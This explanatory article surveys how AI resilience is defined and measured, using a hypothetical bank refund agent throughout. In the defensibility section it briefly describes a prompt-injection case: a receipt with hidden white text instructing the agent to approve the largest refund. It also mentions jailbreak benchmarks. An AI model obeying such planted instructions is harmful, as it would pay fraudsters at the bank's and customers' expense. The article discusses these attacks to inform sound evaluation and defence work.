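# Realistic, broad and reproducible evaluation of AI resilience

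## What is AI resilience, and what kind of test does it call for?

AI resilience is the ability of an AI system to keep its core functions through errors, attacks and changed conditions, to recover what it loses, and to adapt. AI researchers took the concept from systems engineering, where *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) traces definitions of resilience back to about 2005. People also use the phrase when discussing societies and companies rather than AI systems themselves. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to "societal resilience" and notes that others use the phrase to mean business continuity.

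Suppose a bank uses an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) to handle refund requests. The bank and all figures about it are hypothetical. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the payment in the bank's ledger, checks the request against the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. Its core function is to pay each valid refund once, in the right amount, and to pay nothing else. A disturbance is any event, accidental or deliberate, that can lower the agent's performance of this function.

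### The four dimensions

*Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal, divides resilience into robustness, defensibility, recoverability and evolvability.

Robustness is steady, correct output under noise, unusual inputs and unstable operating conditions. If a customer of the bank writes in a mixture of Spanish and English, misspells the shop's name and leaves out the currency, a robust agent still finds the right payment. Li and colleagues picture robustness as a region, within the larger space of everything a model can do, where its output is dependable. The model still produces answers outside this region, but there is no assurance that those answers are correct. They place hallucination, in which a model fluently makes up false information, outside the region.

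Defensibility is the ability to recognise and withstand deliberate attack. For example, a fraudster might upload a receipt with white text on a white background that instructs the agent to approve the largest refund it can. According to Li and colleagues, robustness helps a little here because a steadier system is harder to break. Defences against attackers, however, do little to prevent errors the model makes when no one is attacking it.

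Suppose the connection to the ledger now drops for ten minutes, halfway through a batch of refunds. The agent has to detect that something is wrong, stop paying, work out which refunds went through, and resume without paying anyone twice. This requires recoverability, the ability to detect a loss of function and return to normal operation. In Li and colleagues' scheme, recoverability applies once robustness and defensibility have failed and the system has moved from a normal state to an abnormal one. Means of recovery include rolling a model back to an earlier version and keeping spare copies of data.

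Evolvability is the ability to improve after a disturbance or to adapt to new conditions. Suppose the bank extends its refund window from 30 days to 60, and that same month customers start claiming refunds on gift cards they have already spent. The agent should apply the new window and start checking gift-card balances, without getting worse at the cases it already handled well. Avoiding that decline is hard because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material (catastrophic forgetting). Li and colleagues add that a system should maintain its robustness, defensibility and recoverability as it adapts.

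One event can test several dimensions. The dropped connection tests the agent's robustness if the agent retries after a second and carries on, but it tests recoverability if the agent loses its place in the batch. Li and colleagues list hardware faults under both headings. The dimensions describe how a system responds, so evaluators cannot always tell in advance which one a disturbance will test.

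### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Suppose the bank tests two agents on 500 past requests, and each handles 470 correctly, or 94 percent. Then the ledger fails for ten minutes, and both agents get about half their cases wrong while it is down. One returns to its usual standard two minutes after the ledger comes back. The other has recorded some successful payments as failed, and it keeps paying customers twice until a member of staff resets it at five o'clock. The two agents had the same accuracy on the past requests and the same drop during the outage, but they differed in what happened afterwards.

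NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is revising, defines accuracy as how close a system's results come to the true or accepted values. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If the bank's agent failed only on foreign-currency refunds, the bank could send those to staff, but it couldn't do this if the errors were random.

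NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that every claim of reliability should come with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Resilience covers cases where the failure has already happened or the conditions have changed. The two concepts overlap, though. The paper counts expected drift and hostile conditions among the operating conditions that a claim should specify, and it lists recoverability among the things to report. If the bank includes "ledger outages of up to fifteen minutes" in its stated conditions, an outage becomes a matter of reliability too.

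Resilience is most often confused with robustness, and some researchers have treated the two as the same. Moskalenko and colleagues cite one paper that uses resilience to mean robustness to adversarial attack and another that uses it to mean robustness to faults. They hold that a resilient system must also detect disturbances, degrade gracefully (keep essential services running when it cannot keep them all running), recover quickly and improve under stress.

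Even those who use the word "resilience" broadly define its scope differently. NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event and treats it as part of security, while Li and colleagues treat defence against attack as part of resilience. The disagreement is mostly about classification, but it means that two scores labelled "resilience" may have no measurement in common.

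### What existing tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that people can compare systems by the same standard. The bank's 500 past requests, with the right decision marked on each, would make a small benchmark. The test environment is everything the agent acts on during the test. For the bank, this would be a mock ledger with invented accounts, a copy of the refund policy, and a program that plays the customer. A trial is one attempt by the system at one task. Testers need several trials of each task because identical inputs can give different outputs (non-determinism).

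Testers then have to grade the results. A simple program can check whether the right sum reached the right account, but it cannot easily check whether the agent's message to the customer was truthful. For questions like that, testers often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another system's outputs.

Rabanser and colleagues used all of this on 15 models and two benchmarks. They ran the tasks repeatedly and had a judge model look for violations such as the exposure of personal data. They also used fault injection, which means causing a chosen disturbance on purpose, in a controlled way, to observe the response. Their score for robustness to faults compares accuracy with injected faults (timeouts and error messages from the agent's tools) to accuracy without them:

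fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults ÷ accuracy without faults, 1)

If the bank's agent fell from 90 percent to 72 percent under injected faults, it would score 0.8.

Most testing is narrower. Rabanser and colleagues describe average task success as the dominant measure for agents. Li and colleagues write that most existing methods of AI evaluation rely on algorithm-level measures such as accuracy, recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds) or attack success rate (the share of attacks that get through). These measures suit laboratory tests of a single dimension of resilience. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of recreating real disruptions, such as corrupt data after a natural disaster or a component that fails without warning. They also find a lack of layered, changing scenarios for the separate dimensions, which testers need to follow a system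 from the shock through to its recovery.

They based this view on reading the literature and did not count tests, so "most" is not a measured figure. Their own survey is still consistent with the claim. Of the benchmarks they describe, RoTBench tests the robustness of models that use tools, and JailBreakV-28K tests whether image-and-text models can be made to break their safety rules. TrustLLM is broader, covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics across 16 models, but it does not cover recovery. The review's chapters on recoverability and evolvability describe dozens of methods for repairing and updating models but name no benchmark for either ability.

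Earlier surveys came to much the same conclusion. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, objected that accuracy covers only the test data, which leaves out how a model behaves under attack and how it declines over time. Two years later, Moskalenko and colleagues found that studies very rarely considered more than one resilience property at once. Some measured how much disturbance a system could absorb but not how fast it recovered, while another compared only recovery speeds.

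Rabanser and colleagues are a partial exception. They report twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks set limits, and how badly). But they exclude deliberate attacks, and they don't measure recovery time or track adaptation, so the bank's two agents could get the same fault score.

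### What Li and colleagues recommend

Their remedy is an evaluation system that is high-fidelity, multi-dimensional and reproducible. They want standard test platforms and scenario libraries for sectors such as finance, medicine, transport and industrial control. For the bank, this could mean a library of refund cases that its competitors and suppliers also run. The simulated environments should be varied, change during the test, and include attacks, abnormal data, system faults and sudden changes in surroundings.

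The tests should range from the algorithm to the whole system. At the algorithm level, a tester gives the language model misspelled requests and counts the right answers. At the system level, the tester runs the model with the ledger, the payment tool, the fraud filter and the staff who take over hard cases, any of which can spoil a refund that the model got right. Li and colleagues also want tests of compound disturbances, not only single faults. A fraudster who learns that the ledger is down has an incentive to flood the agent with claims it cannot check. An agent might pass separate tests for outages and fraud but still fail when both happen at once.

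Alongside performance, they propose measuring the computing power that robust training takes, the expense of identifying attacks, and the delay before recovery. They argue that evaluations would otherwise cover security but neglect usefulness. In the extreme case, an agent that refuses every refund has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless for handling refunds. Real defences have milder versions of the same problem. According to the review, most robust training methods raise the cost of training or running a model, in some cases to more than ten times that of ordinary training, and they usually make the model less usable.

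The rest of the list concerns large models and openness. Li and colleagues call for test data that covers long conversations, reasoning over many turns, and tasks that mix text with images or sound. They want simulated attacks that others can rerun, including attacks that adapt to the defence, and ways to examine both a decision and the reasoning behind it. They also want the benchmarks to be shared across an industry.

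The review gives no protocol for reaching these goals. A bank following it would still have to decide how many trials to run, how to check the mock ledger against the real one, how long to wait before declaring that the agent has failed to recover, and how much two laboratories' scores may differ. Meeting some of the goals also makes others harder to meet. For example, an attacker that adapts to each defence will not behave the same way twice, so the attack is harder to reproduce.

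### Fidelity, coverage and reproducibility

Fidelity is how closely a test matches the conditions of use in the respects that affect the result. A mock ledger that answers every query instantly is a poor match for a real one that sometimes stalls, because stalling changes what the agent does. Invented customer names don't reduce fidelity as long as the agent treats them like real ones. NIST similarly says that accuracy figures should always come with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

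Coverage is the share of relevant disturbances and resilience dimensions that a test exercises. Suppose the bank's risk team lists 40 disturbances that could plausibly hit the refund agent, and its test includes twelve: eight kinds of garbled request and four kinds of fraud. The test covers 30 percent of the disturbances and, if the agent handles them all without difficulty, two of the four dimensions. Anyone can reach 100 percent by shortening the list, so a coverage figure means little unless the list appears beside it. A test with high fidelity can still have low coverage. An exact re-enactment of last March's outage would match reality very well but cover only one of the 40 disturbances.

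Li and colleagues use two terms for "reproducible" and define neither: 可复现 ("reproducible") in their recommendation and 可重复性 (more often "repeatability") in their conclusion. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, distinguishes three ideas that matter for tests of AI systems.

- **Repeatability:** the same team with the same setup gets the same result within stated error. The bank measures 94 percent, give or take two points, and its own testers get 93 percent the next day.
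- **Reproducibility:** a different team using the same setup gets the same result within stated error. An outside laboratory takes over the bank's mock ledger, scripts and agent, and gets 95 percent.
- **Replicability:** a different team with its own setup reaches the same conclusion. A second laboratory builds its own ledger and its own customers, and also finds that the agent recovers well from outages but falls for instructions hidden in receipts. Its percentages may be quite different.

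In 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to match usage in other sciences, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A computing paper from 2018 may therefore say "replicated" where one from 2022 says "reproduced". The older usage was closer to that of metrology, the science of measurement, where testing for reproducibility involves different places, operators and measuring systems.

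The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms in yet another way. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, whoever does the work, and replicability means getting consistent results in a new study with new data. In many cases, the National Academies expect a reproduced computation to agree almost bit for bit, which is hard to achieve with an agent whose answers vary between trials. ACM's standard of agreement "with stated precision" suits such an agent better, provided that the testers state the precision.

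ACM's definitions of reproduction and replication can be hard to apply to studies of commercial models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies built on OpenAI's models, all of them in software engineering rather than resilience testing. They concluded that their work was not reproduction, because the models might have changed since the original studies and the published materials had gaps, and that it was not replication, because they had not built everything afresh. Thirteen of the 18 studies had code or data too incomplete to use. None of the other five reproduced fully, though two seemed to reproduce in part.

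## How is resilience measured once a system has been disturbed?

The bank's two agents got the same share of cases wrong while the ledger was down and differed only afterwards, so a measure must include time to distinguish them. The fault score of Rabanser and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent (2026) repeat in their survey of agent metrics, *Defining AI Agents*, does not include time. Engineers who work on earthquakes, power grids and airports have measured recovery for much longer, and they start by drawing a graph.

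### The performance curve

Many engineers use the term "resilience curve" for a graph of how well a system does its job over time, from shortly before a disturbance until some time after it. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms used in critical infrastructure, prefers "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance, not resilience. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues based a measure of resilience on this graph for communities struck by earthquakes.

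Suppose the bank's agent normally resolves 90% of its requests correctly (all figures for the bank are illustrative). When the ledger fails, that share falls to 50% for 20 minutes. It then rises at a constant rate to 86% over the next 40 minutes and stays there for the remaining hour of the test.

The drop is 0.40, and the level regained is 0.86, or 96 percent of normal. Time to recovery depends on what counts as recovered. The agent passes 90 percent of its normal level after 54 minutes and 95 percent after 59, but it never gets back to its normal 0.90. The graph doesn't show time to detection, so the bank would have to search the agent's logs for when it first flagged a fault.

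The area score, R, turns the whole curve into one number:

R = performance summed over the window ÷ undisturbed performance over the same window

The 20 bad minutes contribute 20 × 0.50 = 10. The climb averages 0.68, so it contributes 40 × 0.68 = 27.2, and the last hour contributes 60 × 0.86 = 51.6. The total is 88.8. An undisturbed agent would have reached 120 × 0.90 = 108, so R = 88.8/108 = 0.82.

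A second agent drops to 0.74 when the ledger fails and never recovers. Its total is 120 × 0.74 = 88.8, so its R is also 0.82. The bank could probably accept the first agent, but the second gets about a quarter of its refunds wrong for as long as it runs.

| | Agent that recovers | Agent that stays at 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Time to reach 90 percent of normal | 54 minutes | never |
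| Level at the end | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| R over one hour | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| R over two hours | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| R over four hours | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The agents tie only because the window is two hours long. Over one hour, the agent that never recovers looks better, and over four hours it looks worse. A tester who sets the window after seeing the curves can therefore decide which agent looks better.

A deep, brief dip can have the same area as a shallow, long one, as Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025) point out. Their software package, *RESMETRIC*, computes scores of this kind and also reports how long performance stayed below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.80, the bank's first agent spends 53 minutes below it and the second spends the full two hours. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of disruptions on a metro system, sorts the available measures into magnitude, duration, area and rate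 of change, and recommends using them together. For the bank, that means publishing the drop, the times, the level regained and the length of the window alongside R.

Testers also have to choose which measure of performance to plot on the vertical axis, which can be availability (whether the system responds), productivity (how much it gets done) or quality (how good the results are). When the ledger is unavailable, a well-designed refund agent stops paying refunds, so its productivity falls to zero but its quality doesn't change. A worse agent keeps paying by guesswork, which maintains its productivity but sharply lowers its quality, so it looks more resilient on a productivity curve. Measuring the share of correct resolutions causes a milder version of this problem, because the bank must decide whether a refund that waits for the ledger to come back counts as wrong, unresolved or correctly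 postponed.

*Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) points out that when analysts mark by hand where a dip in performance begins and ends, the resilience scores depend on the analyst and are hard for others to reproduce. The paper instead trains machine-learning models to mark the stages, using simulated wireless networks in which one, two or three of four transmitters failed. On networks of the same kind, the best models' resilience scores were off by less than 1 percent on average. On a simulated airport in severe weather, which the models had not been trained on, the error was between 1.65 and 9.56 percent. These errors are acceptable in return for removing the analyst's judgement from the boundaries, but neither test involved an AI system, whose performance may well be more erratic.

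A curve describes only one event, however carefully it is measured, so one ledger outage at the bank gives the testers a single data point. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on infrastructure, argues that a set of curves from different events gives a better view of what a system can cope with in general.

### What a flat curve leaves out

Woods (2015), a researcher in systems engineering, sorted the many uses of "resilience" into four concepts. The first is rebound, a return to normal after a shock. The second treats resilience as a synonym for robustness. The third, graceful extensibility, is a system's ability to extend its capacity when a surprise exceeds what it can normally handle. The fourth, sustained adaptability, is the ability to keep adapting to new surprises over the long run as conditions change.

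Rebound corresponds roughly to recoverability, and sustained adaptability to evolvability. Defensibility has no separate category because Woods sorts by how a system responds, not by whether someone meant harm. The performance curve is worst at capturing graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes the opposite, brittleness, as a rapid collapse when events push a system beyond its boundaries. A brittle system's performance curve can stay flat until that collapse.

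Suppose fraudulent claims triple for a week. The bank's agent passes the doubtful ones to staff, who keep up, and the share of correct resolutions stays at 0.90, so R is 1. But the staff are now working at 95 percent of their capacity, and if the ledger also slows down, they'll have no time for the extra cases. A system is saturated when current demands have used up its room for manoeuvre. Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation directly, by comparing the room that remains with what current and coming events will need. The bank could report spare staff hours beside R, which would show how little capacity the staff had left during the week of fraud.

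Woods insists that graceful extensibility concerns surprises, meaning events outside the designers' model of the world, not merely rare events within it. This makes it hard to test, because any disturbance a tester writes down is already part of a model. A disturbance the tester anticipated can still surprise the system, however.

### A resilience test for household robots

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) attempts to quantify three of the four concepts. Embodied agents are AI systems that act through a body, in this case simulated robots that fetch and carry things around a house. The framework covers rebound, stability (its version of robustness) and graceful extensibility. It leaves sustained adaptability to longer studies because testers can't easily observe it during a run.

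The first step is to work out what is normal at each point in a task. A robot that spends ten seconds in front of a cupboard may be stuck, or it may be doing what it always does there. The framework therefore groups moments from undisturbed runs by the type of task, the amount left to do and the mode the agent is in. The usual time per step, planning effort, physical effort, progress and risk in each group form its local baseline. For the refund agent, six ledger queries might be routine in a disputed card payment but a sign of trouble in a simple double charge.

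The second step measures rebound as recovery cost. The count starts when the agent first departs from its normal course and stops when it first returns to acceptable execution. Between those moments the framework adds up three kinds of excess over the local baseline: extra thinking, extra physical action, and "state debt", which covers lost progress and added risk. Doing better than the baseline earns no credit. The framework scales each kind of excess by how much it ordinarily varies and combines them into an intensity for each step. Then:

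recovery cost = sum over steps of (step time ÷ normal step time × intensity) ÷ normal work remaining

If the ledger drops when the refund agent has 20 units of normal work left, and the agent spends ten steps of normal length at an intensity of 3 finding out which refunds went through, the penalty is 10 × 3 ÷ 20 = 1.5. With five units left, the penalty would be 6. Dividing by the remaining work makes a long detour near the end of a short task count heavily, which suits a robot carrying one cup better than an agent working through a queue all day.

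The third measure is stability. The framework compares runs that differ slightly, for instance by a reworded instruction with the same meaning. It divides the change in how erratically the agent proceeded by the size of the difference, and keeps the largest ratio as the score, so lower is better. Trying more rewordings can raise the score but never lower it, so two laboratories can compare scores only if they used the same set of rewordings.

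The last step measures stress capacity, the largest stress at which the system still meets the minimum requirements for progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. Testers increase a disturbance along a scale from 0 to 1 and check all five requirements at each setting.

The formula is less strict than the verbal description. It expresses each requirement as a ratio that reaches 1 when the agent just meets it, then averages the lowest few ratios. If it averages the lowest two, and they are 0.8 and 1.3, the result is 1.05, so the agent passes despite missing one requirement by a fifth. The framework also has a strict version that uses only the lowest ratio, but it applies this to individual runs and not to the reported capacity. A bank with a rule against paying anyone twice would want the strict version for both.

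*Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience* (Matei and Zhenirovskyy, 2026) uses the strict rule but not the single scale. It defines "resilience capacity" as the set of all combinations of damage under which a system still meets every requirement. Matei and Zhenirovskyy tested this on a model of a production line with about 110 machines, each of which could lose any fraction of its output. Checking every combination is impossible, so they trained a classifier to choose the most informative ones. After about 2,600 checks, it classified 90 percent of new combinations correctly, compared with 71 percent for random sampling.

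Their method assumes that a system that copes with some level of damage also copes with less. This holds for the production line, but may not hold for an AI agent. A complete ledger outage could trigger the refund agent's instruction to stop, while a ledger that responds slowly, or with yesterday's balances, lets it carry on and pay people twice. Testers who start with the worst case and work down only when the agent fails would miss this failure.

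### What the household test found

The researchers behind the embodied framework ran ten methods for controlling agents on 400 simulated household tasks. They disturbed the physical surroundings, the instructions and the objects, at varying severity. Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. (It wasn't zero to begin with because agents also stumble when nobody disturbs them.) Half of the ten methods give a fair picture of the spread:

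| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Stability score (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL have similar success rates, which differ by only half a percentage point, and each has a stated error of more than four points. But Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times CoPAL's, a difference well outside the error, so success rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

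Recovery cost alone is not enough to judge resilience either. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of the ten methods but fails at most of its tasks. The formula also requires a point at which the agent recovers, so it is undefined for runs where the agent never does. A refund agent that recovers from small faults at low recovery cost but never recovers from large ones could look excellent unless the bank also publishes how many runs never recovered.

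Improving one measure can worsen another. A change meant to reduce one agent's recovery cost lowered it from 59.1 to 33.7, but also lowered the agent's completion score from 0.887 to 0.819. Another change, meant to help under heavy stress, raised the completion score from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled the recovery cost.

The reliability of these numbers depends partly on a judge model, which reads the instruction, the situation and the agent's actions, then rates progress, good sense and efficiency. The framework uses these ratings to train a running estimate of how well the task is going, and it computes stability from jumps in that estimate. If the judge marks down a harmless kind of detour, every agent that takes it will look unstable. The error will also affect stress capacity, because stability is one of its five requirements. The paper gives system logs as the source for recovery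 cost, so that measure depends less on the judge, and the 4.8-fold difference is more reliable than the stability ranking. The paper tests agents built on three different language models but reports no similar comparison for the judge. The obvious check would be to regrade a sample of runs with a second judge model and with people.

Stress capacity also depends on the thresholds, which the testers choose. Say the refund agent's share of correct resolutions is 0.88 at a stress of 0.2, 0.84 at 0.4, 0.79 at 0.6 and 0.60 at 0.8. The stress capacity is 0.4 if the bank requires a share of at least 0.80, but lowering the requirement to 0.78 raises the capacity by half, to 0.6. The stress values themselves are meaningless unless the testers define 0 and 1, for example as a ledger that responds instantly and one that doesn't respond at all. A stress capacity reported without its scale and thresholds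 therefore can't be compared with any other, though a single team can still use it to tell whether version two of its agent is sturdier than version one.

### Silent degradation

In a simulation, testers know the right answer to every task, so they see a drop in performance as it happens. A bank that runs its agent on real customers doesn't know most of the right answers, so it may not notice a drop until people complain.

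Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, uses the term silent degradation for a system that keeps answering on time and in the usual format while its answers get worse. Shelby's example is a lender that gradually starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit model becomes less and less accurate for these customers, but it still scores every application promptly, so every availability measure stays green and no alarm goes off. Engineers of distributed computer systems call a related problem grey failure, in which a component keeps running but doesn't work properly.

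The agent that fell to 0.74 and stayed there illustrates silent degradation if we change the cause. Suppose the ledger is fine, but the supplier of the underlying language model has updated it, and the new version misreads the rules on partial refunds. The agent still replies to everyone within seconds, so its uptime is 100 percent and an area score based on availability would be a perfect 1. Based on correct resolutions, R is 0.82. Both figures are accurate, but the bank's operations team probably monitors only availability.

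Shelby wants to fix this through rules that UK banks already follow. Regulators require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption it may suffer, and firms have tended to think of this as a length of outage. Shelby would extend the tolerance to correctness, so that the bank decides in advance how wrong the agent may be before it counts as having failed. The bank would then watch for changes in the kinds of requests coming in and regularly test the agent on cases with known answers.

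With known-answer cases, the bank can also measure time to detection, which the performance curve doesn't show. If it mixes 50 of them into each hour's work, it expects about five errors in a normal hour and 13 after the bad update, a difference large enough to notice within the first hour or so. With ten cases an hour, it expects one error normally and two or three after the update. That increase could easily be chance, so the agent might go on mispaying customers for most of a day. Using fewer cases therefore lengthens the time to detection even though the agent is the same.

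*The AI Resilience Gap* is a conceptual paper with no measurements, so it doesn't show how often silent degradation happens or how long it usually lasts. Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when a firm reaches a model through an outside supplier's interface, where the version may change without notice. Many firms will want to rely on staff to catch the errors, but Shelby counts this as a safeguard only if the staff exist, still know how to do the work without the AI, and practise it.

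### When people rely on bad advice

Suppose the bank's agent recommends a decision and a member of staff makes it. Whether this protects customers depends on how well staff perform once the recommendations become unreliable. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) offers a stress test that treats the person as the system under test and the AI as the disturbance. Its results come from a reanalysis of five public studies with 1,074 participants.

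For a lasting fall in the quality of advice, Liu divides a person's performance at each stage by their performance before the fall. Liu then reports the largest loss, the average share of function retained (an area score much like R) and whether the person gets back to 90 percent of the starting level. For isolated pieces of bad advice, Liu compares the share of correct answers before and after people see the advice, counting only cases where the advice is wrong.

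The clearest case comes from a chess study with 100 participants. For one group, the quality of an AI adviser fell from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth of thirty decisions. The share of good final moves was 0.696 over the ten decisions before the change, fell to 0.208 over the next five, and rose to 0.328 over the last five. The two later shares are 0.30 and 0.47 of the starting level, which average to a retained function of 0.385. Only 8.3 percent of the players with a usable baseline got back to 90 percent of it. The moves players chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so the drop came from the advice rather than from harder positions or fatigue.

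The score also depends on the baseline here. When Liu used all twenty earlier decisions as the baseline instead of the last ten, retained function rose from 0.385 to 0.443, even though the behavior being scored was the same.

Isolated bad advice did less damage, though still a good deal. In a study of art judgements, participants were right 51 percent of the time before seeing wrong advice and 34 percent afterwards. Among people judging skin conditions, who had on average more than fifteen years' experience in dermatology, accuracy fell from 51 to 44 percent. Liu cautions that the tasks and people differ too much for a direct comparison. In the art study, those who held up best against wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. A bank therefore has to test its staff on both good and bad recommendations, because testing only on bad ones would reward staff who ignore the agent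 altogether.

Two of the other results are relevant to setting up such a test. In a trip-planning study, people appeared to resist bad advice less well at some levels of task complexity than at others, but most of the difference disappeared once Liu accounted for how well they had done on the same cases before the advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but not measurably better at resisting bad advice, so a training course that gives staff a more accurate idea of their own skill may not help their customers.

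These are reanalyses of data that Liu had looked at while developing the measures, so they are better evidence that the measures behave sensibly than that any particular effect is real. The chess players also made only ten decisions after the change and were still improving when the experiment stopped, so we don't know where their performance would have levelled off.

### Does the system do better the second time?

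All the measures so far follow a system through one disturbance. Measuring evolvability requires at least two related disturbances, and the natural measure is how much better the system performs on the second than on the first.

The refund agent scored R = 0.82 in the ledger outage. A month later the payment tool stalls, and the agent scores 0.91. It is tempting to call the difference of 0.09 improvement, but the stall may simply have been an easier problem. To check, the bank can put a fresh copy of the agent, with no record of the first outage, through the same stall:

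gain = R of the experienced agent − R of a fresh copy, both on the second disturbance

If the fresh copy scores 0.88, experience accounts for 0.03 and the rest comes from the easier problem. The second disturbance should be related to the first but not identical, or the agent can do well by repeating a memorised fix. The bank should also divide both agents' performance by the same undisturbed level, the original 0.90. Otherwise an agent whose everyday performance has slipped to 0.80 gets a higher R for the same number of correct refunds, and the bank will mistake forgetting for learning. If engineers rewrote the agent's instructions after the first outage, the gain is due to the agent and its engineers together. That may be just what the bank wants to know, but it isn't a property of the agent alone.

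*RESMETRIC* includes a similar measure. Koenig and colleagues track how a resilience score changes from one dip in performance to the next and call steady improvement "antifragility". They tested it on four machine-learning systems that identify gases from sensors whose readings drift over time. The system that never retrained performed worst overall but received the highest antifragility score, while the one designed for lifelong learning received the lowest. When they changed the method for detecting dips, the score of the system that never retrained nearly doubled, and the lifelong learner had no score because only one dip was detected.

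The case study was a demonstration of the software, and the dips came from drifting sensors, not from planned, repeated disturbances with a fresh copy for comparison. It still shows that a measure of improvement can rank a system with plenty of room to improve above one that was good from the start, so the bank should publish the two R values along with the gain.

Other work does not test a second exposure. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes "durability", which for some systems means how many times they can recover as the stress grows, but it describes the definition of such metrics for wireless networks as largely unexplored. Strzoda and colleagues merged the adaptation stage into the normal one because performance in their simulated networks returned to its old level. Liu's retained-function score gives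 no credit for performance above the starting level, so it couldn't show that a person ended up better than before. The chess players adapted by 12 percentage points within ten decisions, but the adviser's quality fell only once, so the experiment did not test whether they would have coped better with a second fall.

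## How closely must a test match real conditions?

When the bank measures an R of 0.82 on a mock ledger, it wants to know what would happen on the real one. A test that is gentler than reality gives false confidence, because it misses failures that customers will later suffer. A test with flaws of its own raises false alarms, and engineers waste time fixing failures that never happen outside it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in its review of 235 studies of the problem in self-driving cars. Developers of these cars have to rely on simulation, because showing by road driving alone that a car is as safe as a human driver would take hundreds of millions of kilometres.

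### The parts of fidelity

A test can match reality well in one respect and badly in another. The bank can check five parts separately: workload, system configuration, disturbance, people and consequences.

The workload is the mix, order and pace of the tasks. The bank's 500 past requests are real, but if testers feed them to the agent one at a time, they won't reproduce the Monday-morning rush or see any failure that appears only when 60 cases are open at once.

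System configuration covers the model version, tools, safeguards and the interface through which requests arrive. A tester who sends requests straight to the language model, without the fraud filter or the cap on payments, is testing a component that the bank never uses on its own.

The disturbance can be unrealistic too. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) examines simulated rain in tests of a self-driving car's sensors. Engineers can set the rain to a chosen number of millimetres an hour and repeat it exactly, but the paper argues that the simulated rain must also resemble real rain and that the sensors must respond to both in the same way. Matching the length of a ledger outage isn't enough either, because the agent may stop when the connection is dead but carry on when it is only slow.

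The people involved include customers, fraudsters, the staff who take over hard cases and the security team that watches for attacks. If the test replaces the staff with a program that always decides correctly, it will make the whole system look more resilient than it is. Leaving out the security team will make the system look less resilient than it is, because nobody can stop an attack partway through.

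Consequences are the changes that the agent's actions cause. On a real ledger, a double payment changes the balance that the agent reads next, so one mistake can cause another. If a test resets its mock ledger after each case, the double payment can't affect later cases.

Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly divide driving tests into the road and weather, other road users, sensors, the estimate of the car's position, steering and brakes, and the control computer. Each can be real or simulated, so a real car can drive among virtual pedestrians. They don't assume that more physical parts make a test's evidence stronger, because that depends on the claim. Testing a claim about stopping distance requires real brakes but probably not real pedestrians.

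Their review found that only 61 of the 235 studies (26 percent) reported measures from more than one of four categories: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes. A study that makes simulated camera images more lifelike therefore often gives no evidence that this changes how the car drives.

### From question sets to live exercises

Testers can choose among six broad kinds of setting. The table shows what each would look like for the bank.

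| Setting | Workload | Configuration | Disturbance | People | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Selected cases | Often the model alone | Only what fits in the text | None | None |
| Replayed logs | Real requests in real order | Whole agent, recorded tool answers | Whatever the logs contain | Recorded | None |
| Simulated environment | Invented, but responds to the agent | Whole agent, mock tools | Chosen by the testers | Simulated | Simulated, and can build up |
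| Physical testbed | Chosen by the testers | Real equipment, in part | Chosen, and physically real | Staff can take part | Real but contained |
| Shadow operation | Live | Whole agent, actions blocked | Whatever happens that week | Real, but unaffected by the agent | None |
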